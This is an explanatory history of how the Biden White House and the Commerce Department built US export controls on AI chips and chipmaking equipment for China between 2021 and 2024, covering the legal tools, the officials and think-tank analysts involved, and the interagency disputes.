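# How the Biden White House built its export controls on AI chips, 2021 to 2024

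## Chips, export law and what Biden inherited

Between 2021 and 2024, President Joe Biden's administration used US export law to cut China off from the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and from much of the machinery that makes advanced chips. The National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates security policy across departments, developed the plan under Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, wrote the rules and enforces them. It issued the first large round in October 2022 and tightened the rules in October 2023 and December 2024. According to *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, BIS has defended the controls mainly on military grounds, arguing that China could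 use advanced chips to modernise its armed forces, develop nuclear weapons and conduct espionage.

The Biden administration didn't need a new law to control AI chip exports. Congress had passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018, and the first Trump administration had already used several of the same legal tools on the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC.

### The chips and the companies behind them

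An AI chip is a processor suited to training and running large AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many calculations at once. To train a model, developers link thousands of them in a data centre and split the work among them. Two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design the leading GPUs. When the controls began, Nvidia's top chips were the A100 and the newer, more powerful H100.

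Nvidia and AMD design these chips and send the designs to foundries, companies that make chips for other firms. They mainly use Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). In January 2020 Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* named TSMC, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States among the few companies able to make the most sophisticated chips. China's leading chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), was some way behind. The industry expresses such gaps in nanometres, originally the size of a chip's smallest features, and a smaller number implies a more powerful chip. According to GAO, the most advanced factories worked at 65 nanometres in 2005 and reached 3 nanometres in 2022.

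Chip factories make chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Machines deposit a layer of material on the wafer, print a circuit pattern on it with light, etch the pattern into the layer and inspect the result, repeating the cycle many times. The Dutch company ASML dominates the printing step, called lithography. Its most advanced machines use lasers to generate extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light and giant mirrors to focus it, which lets them print very narrow circuits. No other company makes EUV machines, according to Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024). ASML also sells older machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light.

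For the other steps, factories rely heavily on three American firms, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (which specialises in inspection), and on Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron. Chip designers depend on a few suppliers of design software. The market leaders are two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and the German-American Siemens EDA, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

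China was a large customer for all of this. In 2014 its government adopted a plan to build a world-leading chip industry by 2030. US exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion that year to $6.8 billion in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Those figures exclude American sales that passed through other countries.

### How an export control works

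BIS regulates "dual-use" items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Its Commerce Control List describes these items by their technical parameters and gives each a classification number. Depending on the item and its destination, the exporter may need a licence from BIS before shipping. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State review applications alongside Commerce. When they disagree, the case can go through a series of committees, as far as the president. An executive order gives BIS 90 days to decide an application or refer it upwards.

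BIS also states in advance how it will judge applications. It may review them case by case, with no presumed outcome, or apply a presumption of denial, which means it normally refuses unless the applicant provides enough evidence to justify approval.

The Entity List names foreign organisations that the government believes, on specific evidence, are acting or likely to act against US national security or foreign policy interests. Suppliers need a licence to send these organisations goods that would not otherwise require one. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

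One of BIS's two ways of acting quickly is the is-informed letter, which tells a named company that it now needs a licence for certain products. The requirement takes effect at once, without a published rule. The Wire China, a news outlet that covers Chinese business, reports that officials privately told Nvidia in August 2022 that it needed a licence to sell the A100 and H100 to China. The public learned of the restrictions, which also covered AMD, on 1 September, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*.

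The other is the interim final rule, a regulation that takes effect before BIS has considered public comments and that BIS can revise afterwards. BIS told GAO that it chose this form for the October 2022 and October 2023 rules partly to prevent stockpiling, since months of public consultation would have given buyers time to stock up. This approach caused some confusion. Companies complained to GAO that the rules were unclear, and BIS published its replies to comments on the first rule only when it issued the next round a year later.

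### The foreign direct product rule

Suppose a foundry in Taiwan sells a chip to a buyer in China, and the chip never enters the United States. US export law applies to American-made goods wherever they go, and to foreign-made goods that contain enough American parts. For many high-tech products bound for China, those parts had to make up more than 25 per cent of the product's value. The Taiwanese chip would normally fall well short of that.

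Under the foreign direct product rule, US export law can cover a chip because of how it was made, rather than what it contains. Suppose a Taiwanese company's foundry in Taiwan etches its wafers on a machine from Applied Materials. If the machine is the product of certain American technology or software and is essential to making the chip, the law treats it as a "major component" of the plant. The plant's chips can then fall under US export law. A machine built outside the United States also counts if it is the product of the specified American technology.

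That settles jurisdiction, but the foundry may not need a licence. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, that depends on the chip's classification, destination, use and user. In the version that the Trump administration wrote in 2020, the foundry needed a licence if it knew that the chip was going to Huawei. The October 2022 rule added versions for advanced computing chips bound for China and for supercomputers there. If BIS refuses the licence, the Taiwanese foundry cannot lawfully make the sale.

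Because advanced chip factories everywhere use American equipment, the rule can reach very far. Kevin Wolf, who ran the US export control system from 2010 to 2017, says this dependence brings every chip "on the planet" made in such factories under US controls (cited in Farrell and Newman, 2023, *How the U.S. Stumbled Into Using Chips as a Weapon Against China*).

### Huawei, SMIC and the Dutch machine

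BIS put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, on the Entity List in May 2019, together with 68 affiliates in 26 countries and territories. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) bases the decision on a federal indictment that accused Huawei of violating US sanctions on Iran. According to WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*, many outside experts thought the Trump administration was also acting on a broader fear that Huawei's 5G networks would help Chinese spies and saboteurs. On paper the listing was severe, because it required a license for everything subject to US export law, and applications faced a presumption of denial.

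The listing hurt Huawei much less than officials had predicted. Gregory Allen, an analyst at CSIS, told The Wire China that the episode was "a humbling experience" for the administration, because suppliers argued that goods which never left American shores were not US exports. According to the Commerce Department's *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List*, Huawei also kept designing its own chips with American software and had overseas foundries make them on American equipment. Both accounts describe ways around the listing, because a listing restricts only goods that US law already covers. BIS had also limited the effect with a temporary general licence, which let some business with Huawei continue until August 2020 so that customers could keep existing networks and phones running.

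The administration responded by rewriting the foreign direct product rule. Until then the rule had applied only where both the American input and the foreign product were on the control list for national security reasons, as the law firm Wiley explained in *Commerce Ramps Up Huawei Export Restrictions*. BIS announced the new version in an interim final rule, printed in the Federal Register (2020), that took effect on 15 May 2020. The new version covered chips that foreign foundries made to Huawei's designs on equipment derived from American technology. Foundries had until mid-September to ship chips already in production.

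This left Huawei free to buy foreign chips that other companies had designed. In August BIS closed that route by extending the rule to chips destined for Huawei "whether or not specifically designed by or for Huawei", as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb put it in *BIS Further Tightens Export Restrictions on Huawei*. In the final rule, *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), BIS presented the change as a response to public comments and added 38 more affiliates to the list. A similar pattern followed under Biden, as BIS issued a rule, companies found what it had missed, and BIS wrote a wider one.

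Wolf told WIRED that the 2020 rule was a departure because it covered items "that were not sensitive, that were not on the control list". He added that people expected it to remain an exception. But Alan Estevez, who took charge of BIS in spring 2022, recalled that "we started using it like candy."

BIS added SMIC to the Entity List on 18 December 2020, a month before Trump left office. It cited China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which ties commercial technology to the armed forces, and evidence of dealings between SMIC and military-industrial companies. The terms were less strict than Huawei's. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) set a presumption of denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres and below, and case-by-case review for everything else. SMIC was still mostly making older kinds of chip, and a Commerce official described the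 rule as "a forward-looking technology redline", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020). Because of the word "uniquely", the presumption of denial didn't cover the many machines that can make both older and newer chips, so BIS could go on licensing them.

The most consequential restriction on Chinese chipmaking came from the Dutch government, which did not renew ASML's licence to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. It had granted the licence in 2018 for a machine priced at $150 million, and press reports identified the customer as SMIC. US officials looked for a way to block the sale, but Commerce audited the machine and found that its American content fell below the 25 per cent threshold, according to one of Reuters' unnamed sources. So they tried to persuade the Dutch instead, and in June 2019 Secretary of State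 Mike Pompeo urged the prime minister, Mark Rutte, to stop the sale. The licence expired unused on 30 June. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, he received an American intelligence report on what China might do with the technology.

Fortune attributes the EUV ban to "U.S. rules imposed in 2019", but the Reuters account is more detailed, and the Dutch government's public licence database supports Reuters' dates. The block on EUV depended on a Dutch government decision, and ASML went on shipping DUV machines to China.

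All of this fitted officials' long-standing effort to keep China one or two generations behind in chips, a generation being roughly one step down in nanometres. GAO also describes a long-standing policy of staying "a couple of generations ahead". Such a policy lets companies keep selling older technology and lets China advance as long as the leaders advance too. Sullivan publicly abandoned it in September 2022.

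Biden therefore inherited a way to apply American export controls to foreign factories, but most of the existing controls targeted particular companies. Such controls were easy to avoid. Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, and because BIS did not list the new company, Honor could again work with American suppliers, the Congressional Research Service found. A Chinese AI developer that was not on any list could still buy Nvidia's best chips.

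### Main steps, January 2021 to January 2025

| Date | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2021 | Biden takes office | |
| By early 2022 | Biden approves the planned controls | The Wire China |
| January to spring 2022 | BIS receives information from the NSC and begins work on the first rule | GAO |
| February 2022 | The US turns the foreign direct product rule on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine | The Wire China |
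| August 2022 | Officials tell Nvidia that it needs a licence to sell the A100 and H100 to China | The Wire China |
| 16 September 2022 | Sullivan announces the aim of the largest possible lead | The Wire China |
| 7 October 2022 | BIS releases the October 2022 rule on AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment | GAO |
| January 2023 | The Netherlands and Japan agree to restrict their own chipmaking equipment | The Wire China |
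| 17 October 2023 | BIS releases the October 2023 rule, in two parts | GAO |
| 5 December 2024 | BIS publishes the December 2024 rule on memory chips and chipmaking equipment and adds 140 organisations to the Entity List | Congressional Research Service |
| 15 January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that the second Trump administration later rescinds | Congressional Research Service |

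## The argument about computing power and the officials who made it

A small group of analysts who joined the Biden administration in 2021 made the case for restricting all of China rather than one company at a time. They had published much of their reasoning before they joined. They argued that AI systems improve predictably as developers use more computing power, and that very few suppliers make the hardware this requires. Nearly all of those suppliers were in the United States or allied countries, so Washington and its allies could limit the progress of China's AI developers.

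### Why computing power

Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University professor who became one of Biden's AI advisers, says he became convinced of the argument about computing power between 2018 and 2020. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, he called a 2020 paper on "scaling laws" probably the strongest technical signal of the period. In that paper, Dario Amodei and colleagues, some of whom later founded the AI company Anthropic, found that each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a language model cut its prediction errors by roughly the same proportion, so a developer could estimate the gain from a larger training run before paying for it.

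GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in May 2020, seemed to support this. Buchanan described it that summer in *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, an essay for Foreign Affairs. The model had 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and training it took the equivalent of running 3,640 quadrillion calculations per second for a day. Given a headline and a one-sentence summary, it could write paragraphs that readers would struggle to recognise as machine-written.

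Buchanan also cited OpenAI's estimate that the computing power behind the leading AI projects had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Under Moore's law, the basic power of the best chips doubles every two years, which explains only about an eightfold increase. He attributed the rest to running many chips in parallel and to designing chips for machine learning.

Buchanan had argued in July 2019 that a government could control computing power. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee titled *Export Control Reform Implementation*, he divided AI into data, algorithms and computing power. Companies already guard their data, he said, so export controls would add little. Researchers usually publish their algorithms, and he said decades of experience had shown that attempts to control the export of computer code are "usually futile". Computing power comes from physical machines, which are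 easier to track and stop. He thought any useful controls would probably fall on this hardware, particularly the equipment for making specialised AI chips. They would work only if allies joined, because so much of the engineering expertise was abroad.

The number of suppliers was also small and shrinking. Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, counted 94 companies that made, or planned to make, chips at 180 nanometres or below. At 45 nanometres there were 26, and at 5 nanometres only three. Firms had dropped out as costs rose, and a factory for the most advanced chips cost more than $10 billion. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan held over 90 per cent of the world market for chipmaking equipment, while China produced about 2 per cent.

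Developers can also improve a model without more computing power. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed about as well as some of OpenAI's best and, by DeepSeek's own figures, cost far less to build and run. According to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks to an Unstable World*, the release overturned a widespread assumption in Washington that the American lead was comfortable. Sullivan rejects the idea that it discredited the controls, pointing out in The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* that DeepSeek's own chief executive had repeatedly named chips as the company's main constraint. Better algorithms let a developer do more with the same chips, but a rival with more chips can use those algorithms too.

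The premise that chips are scarce has held up well. By May 2026 chip production had become "a binding constraint" on how fast the industry could add computing power, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2026). But Buchanan told ChinaTalk that a lead in computing power only gives the United States time, and that the country gets "zero points" if it doesn't use that time.

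### What the papers recommended

Much of the policy writing came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation founded at Georgetown University in January 2019. In February 2020 its researchers published *Agile Alliances* (Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues, 2020), which lists ten ways for the United States to work with allies on AI. Tarun Chhabra, who later ran the NSC's technology office, was one of the five authors.

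They proposed, under the heading "Exploit hardware chokepoints", that Washington work with the Netherlands and Japan to control lithography machines, and with Japan to control deposition, etching and inspection machines. They wanted to make China more likely to keep depending on imported AI chips. If those controls came into force, they wrote, the United States, Taiwan and South Korea should "coordinate on the terms" for exporting leading-edge AI chips to China. That wording implies that at least some exports would continue.

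Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn set out the fullest version two months later. They thought China's heavily subsidised factories might catch up, but only if the three equipment-making countries kept selling them machines. Export rules already covered lithography equipment capable of 45 nanometres or below, but governments typically granted licences for it. Khan and Flynn wanted governments to stop granting these licences and to adopt a presumption of denial for other kinds of machine that the three countries dominated. The proposal was broad, since the industry had begun mass production at 45 nanometres in 2007.

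Chinese factories would then run their existing machines until they wore out. Khan and Flynn estimated that China's share of world chipmaking capacity would fall from 15.2 to 10.6 per cent, or from 3 to 0.2 per cent if capacity was weighted towards advanced chips. The calculation assumes that China loses all its capacity at 45 nanometres and below, so it describes the effect of a complete and lasting embargo. It doesn't cover how likely the three governments were to impose one.

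By contrast, they wanted exporting countries to keep selling China chips "for peaceful commercial purposes" and to refuse only the armed forces and the surveillance apparatus. They argued that a complete cutoff would push Chinese buyers to Chinese foundries, giving those foundries the business they needed to grow. China's continued dependence on foreign chips would also give democracies leverage over Beijing's conduct on human rights and regional security.

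Khan and Flynn expected the equipment makers to lose little in the long run. World demand for chips would stay the same, so factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would expand and order the machines that China could no longer buy. They conceded that the companies might lose revenue in the near term and suggested joint research funding as compensation.

Buchanan wrote in his Foreign Affairs essay that the United States and its allies could slow China's AI development by "choking off the chip supply" or by withholding chipmaking machines. He worried that either measure might eventually help China, because its own chip industry would face less Western competition. He thought controls on the machines looked most promising, since China was less likely to develop those by itself. He added that time to act was probably running out.

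In CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (January 2021), Khan again advised limiting China's access to key inputs and keeping it dependent on imports of advanced chips, above all the logic chips that perform AI calculations.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to study how AI could strengthen national security, came to a similar view in its 750-page report of 2021. It called for the United States and its allies to coordinate export controls on advanced chipmaking equipment, WIRED notes. The commission also wanted clearer rules for using such controls. In *Technology Protection* (2021), a chapter of detailed proposals, it asked the president to issue an executive order setting out guiding principles, including that controls would not "supplant investment and innovation".

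By June 2021, the White House's review of American supply chains had recommended controls on chipmaking equipment, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Recommended by White House* (2021). The review also acknowledged that American chipmakers depended heavily on sales to China, which was a difficulty for anyone who wanted to go further.

### The people who took it into government

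Jason Matheny connected the two institutions as CSET's founding director and a member of the AI commission. Chhabra, Khan and Buchanan all worked under him at CSET, and the acknowledgements of *Agile Alliances* thank Matheny and Khan for their help. Chris McGuire, who led research at the commission, told The Wire China that the group had seen a chokepoint in the chip supply chain, and that the Trump administration had "demonstrated we had the regulatory tools to cut the Chinese off."

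All five joined the Biden administration in 2021. Sullivan had decided that the overlap of technology and national security would define his time in office, and he created a new NSC directorate for it "from whole cloth", as he put it in ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*. Chhabra led the directorate. Buchanan, who had studied cyber operations before AI, was a director for technology and national security and later the White House special adviser on AI, according to CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). Khan worked on AI policy in the White House and, with Chhabra, on the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidised American chip factories. WIRED describes McGuire as a State Department official when he joined the work on the controls, but Buchanan includes him in the small group that arrived at the White House in 2021.

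Matheny left in 2022 to run RAND, a research organisation that often works for the government. Buchanan recalls him asking whether the group could find ten more opportunities like this one. They later did something similar with biology equipment, but Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he knew of nothing else on the same scale.

CSET began with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a funder aligned with the effective altruism movement, whose causes range from global health to "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". The connection has attracted criticism. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* links the October 2022 rule to officials who had overlapped at CSET and in the White House science office. It also notes that Matheny had earlier researched existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. CSIS views the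 officials' work more favorably, calling the controls "a bold act of bureaucratic foresight" because they came a month before ChatGPT made AI's importance obvious.

The grant shows who paid for the research, and Matheny's background makes it likely that he took the dangers of advanced AI seriously, but neither fact shows that the funder's concerns determined the recommendations. Khan and Flynn based their argument on market shares, weapons and surveillance, and Buchanan based his on technological competition with China. Neither text mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that outperforms people at every kind of intellectual work.

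Several members of the group still have a stake in how people judge the policy. Chhabra now leads national security policy at Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI developers, and Khan is at the Institute for Progress, a think tank focused on innovation. They describe the events of 2021 and 2022 first-hand, but they are also defending their own work.

### From the machines to the chips

The new staff began with chipmaking equipment. One former official told WIRED that this work started during the presidential transition. Without advanced equipment, SMIC could not build leading factories and China could not produce its own equivalent of Nvidia. Chinese AI developers would therefore stay dependent on American suppliers, as Khan had recommended.

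But a dependent customer still gets the chips and can train a large model on them. If a model's performance depends on how much computing power goes into it, it makes little difference whether the chips come from a Chinese foundry or a Taiwanese one. Some officials concluded in 2021 that keeping China dependent was no longer enough. Nobody knew what a language model trained on vast numbers of the best chips could do, and these officials didn't want China to be the first to build one.

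They therefore extended the plan to the AI chips themselves. According to The Wire China, they also decided to use the foreign direct product rule, so that the ban would apply to companies in other countries too.

Extending the controls to chips abandoned part of Khan and Flynn's original proposal, which was to keep selling chips to China so that Chinese foundries would not gain those customers. Once Washington stopped the sales, the customers had a strong reason to buy at home, and only the controls on chipmaking equipment could prevent Chinese foundries from supplying them. The chip ban therefore made the equipment controls more important, and those could not fully work without the cooperation of the Netherlands and Japan.

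### Weapons, surveillance and general AI

The administration justified the October 2022 rule on military grounds and also said it wanted to curb human rights abuses that rely on surveillance technology. Engineers use supercomputers to simulate nuclear weapons and the flight of hypersonic missiles, and intelligence agencies use them to break codes. Advanced chips make this work faster. Buchanan says that he and his colleagues cited nuclear weapons and "cryptologic modeling" when they justified the controls, before they even considered very powerful AI.

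Former officials now describe a wider set of motives. WIRED spoke to more than ten of them and outside experts, some on condition of anonymity, and found that they did not all remember the same one:

- Some say they were explicitly thinking about AGI.
- Others worried about particular uses of AI, such as propaganda, automated hacking and the design of biological weapons.
- Others say their concern had little to do with AI. They point to reports that a Chinese company may have used American software to design chips for a supercomputer that helped develop hypersonic missiles.

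Some also feared that a lead in AI would compound. If a powerful system can help to build a better one, the first country to build one pulls further ahead with each new system, and its rivals may never catch up. On that view, delaying a rival by even a few years could be decisive, which makes a costly policy easier to justify.

The best reason to think the stated grounds were incomplete is that the controls were so broad. A rule based on a chip's performance affects a Chinese hospital's research group as well as a weapons laboratory, and WIRED observed that the policy could set back Chinese work on disease and climate. A narrower rule could have dealt with known military buyers. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls "are not primarily about semiconductors themselves" but about the pursuit of advanced AI, which needs enormous computing power.

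The military grounds were not necessarily a pretence. Khan and Flynn had listed code-breaking, hypersonic missiles and nuclear weapons in April 2020, long before there was a rule to defend. A narrow rule would also have been as easy to avoid as the earlier company listings. The interviews about AGI date from 2025, after ChatGPT had made such concerns respectable, so some of the people involved may remember their earlier thinking as more far-sighted than it was.

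Buchanan answers that the controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". He told ChinaTalk that everything in the official justification was true, and that the importance of computing power made the controls worthwhile whether or not AGI ever arrived. This defends the policy but doesn't explain why each official supported it. Buchanan was also open about the AI motive while in office. At a public event in December 2024, he listed "making sure the Chinese don't build this technology on their own" among the administration's priorities.

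The second Trump administration offers a partial test of his claim. Dean Ball, who worked on its AI plan as a White House adviser until August 2025, told TIME that most people in the administration thought the idea of AI rapidly improving itself was "overblown and unlikely to happen". Most of Biden's chip controls still remained in place that summer, so officials could evidently support them without expecting that. But the administration later let Nvidia sell China the H200, its second most powerful chip, in return for a share of the revenue. People who expect less from AI may accept controls in general but be quicker to trade some of them away.

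### Sullivan's exercise in the Situation Room

In 2022, the year of the first rule, Sullivan started a planning exercise to prepare for the possible arrival of AGI, he told TIME. The exercise is further evidence that senior officials took AGI seriously that year. Participants from the Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce, the White House science office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence met in the White House Situation Room.

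They tried to anticipate what the United States and China would each do in an AI race, "playing them against each other to see how the race might unfold", in Sullivan's words. The Verge describes a broader exercise, with scenarios that included trade wars, real wars and "possibly even the arrival of AGI". The details and results remain classified, and both accounts rely on Sullivan.

Neither article gives a month for the exercise. It may have come before or after the October rule, so it isn't proof that fear of AGI led to the controls. It does show that the NSC's leaders and the departments that would have to carry out any response were considering the possibility of AGI. Sullivan has disclosed that every scenario assumed future administrations would keep the export controls. He now says this may have been "a failure of imagination on my part".

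## From a White House proposal to the president's approval

Chhabra's directorate had a plan and Sullivan's backing in 2021, but only BIS could issue an export control. Several departments also had a stake in a rule that would cut off China's AI developers. The NSC staff therefore had to take the plan through the interagency process, the series of meetings in which the White House and the departments settle a policy. Working-level officials usually meet first and pass their disagreements up to deputy secretaries, then to cabinet members and finally to the president.

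The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) gives the most detailed account of that process, in a history of the administration's China strategy based on interviews with 33 former Biden officials. Carnegie thanks people from both sides of the argument, including Sullivan, Chhabra and Wally Adeyemo, the deputy Treasury secretary. It also warns that some interviewees may have portrayed themselves too favorably.

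By that account, Chhabra and McGuire worked with the NSC's international economics staff to find weak points in the chip supply chain and the legal powers the government could use to target them. They consulted the Pentagon and the White House science office, and had informal contacts at the leading AI companies. They wanted to move fast because they assumed that a small restriction early in the growth of computing power would have a large effect later. By summer 2021 they had set out their approach in an internal strategy paper. The Principals Committee, the cabinet-level meeting that the national security adviser chairs, approved it.

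A first version of the controls was ready by late 2021. Staff kept much of the work secret so that China would not learn how large it was. Several former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra got Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to cooperate. Those four departments also review licence applications, so he needed their support to pass the rule and to run it afterwards. A former Commerce official said he and his colleagues used the existing law and "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go."

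Buchanan found the process slow. He told ChinaTalk that after he made a point in one meeting, someone replied that "Professor Buchanan" had worked out the theory, but that "what we're doing here is practice." But he thinks some delay was right, because the government was about to cut a huge country off from an important technology and cost a very large American company sales.

### The Treasury's objection

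The departments agreed that some controls were necessary but disagreed about how far they should go and how well they would work. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Pentagon, State and Energy sided with the NSC. Commerce, the US Trade Representative and the Treasury were more sceptical, and the Treasury was the most outspoken.

Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and Adeyemo wanted to keep China dependent on American technology for longer. Their officials expected China to catch up in chips whatever Washington did. Until then, they argued, that dependence would give the United States leverage in negotiations over AI. They argued that a cutoff would push Beijing to build its own chip industry and could leave the United States facing a rival that was nearly as capable and no longer needed American suppliers.

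Khan, too, had favoured continued chip sales in 2020, but he counted on equipment controls to keep China dependent. Treasury officials doubted that anything would hold China back for long.

Supporters of the controls replied that Beijing was already trying to replace American suppliers, so the dependence would not last. In the meantime, they argued, American chips would help the Chinese armed forces and state hackers develop AI faster. Biden sided with the NSC. He reportedly thought it was common sense not to give China technology that could endanger American lives. But the dispute, together with industry lobbying, delayed the final decision and made the rollout more cautious.

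Sullivan says he ran a fair process. In 2026, an interviewer for The Wire China told him that Yellen felt cut out of presidential decisions on economic issues with China. He replied that the Treasury had "an important voice at the table" on technology controls, even if its views did not always prevail. Yellen's complaint was about tariffs and similar questions, so it doesn't directly contradict him.

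He told ChinaTalk that he tried to combine the roles of two predecessors: Brent Scowcroft, who acted as an honest broker between departments, and Zbigniew Brzezinski, who had a theory of world politics and pushed it. Those roles were hard to combine on the chip controls because the staff who organised the debate had also written the proposal.

### The same weapon against Russia

While the China plan was still secret, Russia was massing troops on Ukraine's border. At a Christmas party in December 2021, Sullivan asked why the United States would not use the tool it was planning for China against Russia, according to two people who spoke to The Wire China. He meant the foreign direct product rule, which Washington applied to Russia right after the full-scale invasion in February 2022, more than seven months before it published the China rule.

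The controls on Russia then helped advance those on China. *With New Crackdown, Biden Wages Global Campaign on Chinese Technology* (The New York Times, October 2022) reported that the China effort had gained momentum that year as officials tested powerful economic tools on Russia. The war also made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan seem more real to the officials.

The two campaigns differed in how they treated allies. The reporter Karen Freifeld (2022) noted that spring that BIS officials had helped to bring together 33 countries that restricted exports to Russia. The American rule exempted countries with similar controls of their own. Estevez offered the same bargain on China at a public event three weeks after the October 2022 rule (CNAS, *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez*, 2022), but no ally had publicly joined the China controls by then.

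Washington also told Russia roughly what controls to expect, hoping the threat would deter an invasion. It had little reason to warn China, whose buyers could have used the time to stock up.

### Approval in principle, then the details

Published accounts of the timing seem to conflict. According to The Wire China, Biden had signed off on the controls by early 2022. But Estevez, who ran the bureau that issued them, told WIRED that he heard about the plan only after he arrived that spring, when Chhabra and Matheny told him over breakfast that they were planning something big and would need his help. According to the Carnegie history, the high-level debate continued until October.

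The accounts are consistent if Biden approved the controls in principle and left the details for later. The cabinet-level committee had accepted the general approach in summer 2021, and Sullivan's remark at the Christmas party suggests that the foreign direct product rule was already part of the plan by December. According to GAO, BIS began work on the rule between January and spring 2022, so its career staff may have started before their new chief took office. The plan had existed for some time when he learned of it at the breakfast.

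After the president's approval, officials still had to decide which chips and machines the rule would cover, how to define them, and what would happen to foreign-owned factories in China. Those choices determined how much the policy would cost and achieve. Estevez said at the CNAS event that the rule might be the most complex BIS had ever issued.

Top officials described the plan to American executives in spring 2022, The New York Times reported. Estevez later said that the rule was not a complete shock to industry.

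### Who did what at Commerce

Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, wanted her department to have a larger role in national security. When she called Estevez in 2021 to recruit him, he recalls telling her, "You're going to have to sell me on this." He was unimpressed by the chance to help oversee the chip subsidies that Congress was considering, since $50 billion was "not a lot of money" to someone from the Pentagon. An appeal to public service worked better. A week later, the former defense secretary Ash Carter called to tell Estevez he had "better do it", but he had already accepted.

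Estevez had spent 36 years at the Defense Department, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), and then worked for the consulting firm Deloitte. At the department he had been in charge of logistics and later the second most senior official for buying weapons. He also oversaw DARPA, the department's research agency. He said at the CNAS event that Raimondo chose him partly because he looked at exports from a national security perspective and was "not an export control lawyer". The Senate confirmed him on 31 March 2022.

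Two assistant secretaries worked under him. Thea Kendler ran export administration, which writes BIS's rules and handles licences, and took part in the talks with allies. Her deputy was Matthew Borman, a long-serving career official. Matthew Axelrod ran export enforcement, which investigates violations. That autumn he also warned universities about research they should not share. Kendler later called deciding what to control "a fraught process", in which officials did their best with information that kept changing.

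Raimondo's position is less clear. The Carnegie history places her closer to the Treasury than to the NSC, and in December 2024 she called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand". But Estevez said in October 2022 that she had told him, "Go protect national security." He told The Wire China in 2026 that the "fool's errand" remark was about time, because they both believed that China would eventually find ways around the controls and that the United States therefore had to keep advancing as well. On that reading, she supported the controls but expected less from them than Chhabra did. This fits her department's argument in 2023 for a looser limit on chips than the other agencies wanted.

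Estevez is also hard to place in the economic camp. He calls the argument for keeping China dependent "specious", because Chinese companies have repeatedly learned a foreign technology and then taken over its market. He also said in 2022 that he did not consult his counterpart for trade at Commerce before acting. He was publicly defending a rule he had just issued, and he had an interest in sounding firm. Even so, his statements make it unlikely that he and Chhabra disagreed about the purpose of the controls.

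### How many items to control

Estevez told WIRED that in 2022 the White House wanted to restrict more items than Commerce did, while Commerce wanted a more tailored list. He and Chhabra "argued all the time", he said, but "moving in the same direction was not the issue."

Chipmaking equipment made this hard, because many machines can produce both older and newer chips. A broad list is more likely to cover every machine that China could use for advanced chips, but it also stops sales to factories that make chips for cars and washing machines. American suppliers lose that business, and foreign competitors may pick it up. With a narrow list, American companies keep more of their sales, but China may buy permitted machines and use them to make advanced chips.

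People usually attribute Commerce's caution to its responsibility for economic growth, and Estevez also gave another reason at the CNAS event. He said that stopping an American company from selling a product that is available all over the world may feel good but doesn't remove the threat. So a tailored list can make sense even to someone who cares only about security.

The final rule covered equipment for factories making logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres and below, along with advanced memory chips. Licence applications for Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial, while BIS would judge those for foreign-owned factories in China case by case. Factories could keep making chips at 28 nanometres and above. Khan and Flynn had proposed a stricter limit of 45 nanometres in 2020, which would have restricted much more. The rule still covered technology well behind the frontier, since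 leading companies were already producing chips at 7 and 5 nanometres.

Estevez has not said which items the White House wanted and failed to get, so there is no way to tell how much each side conceded. Buchanan says his own view was "always maximalist", but that Sullivan had to balance concerns that a technical adviser could ignore.

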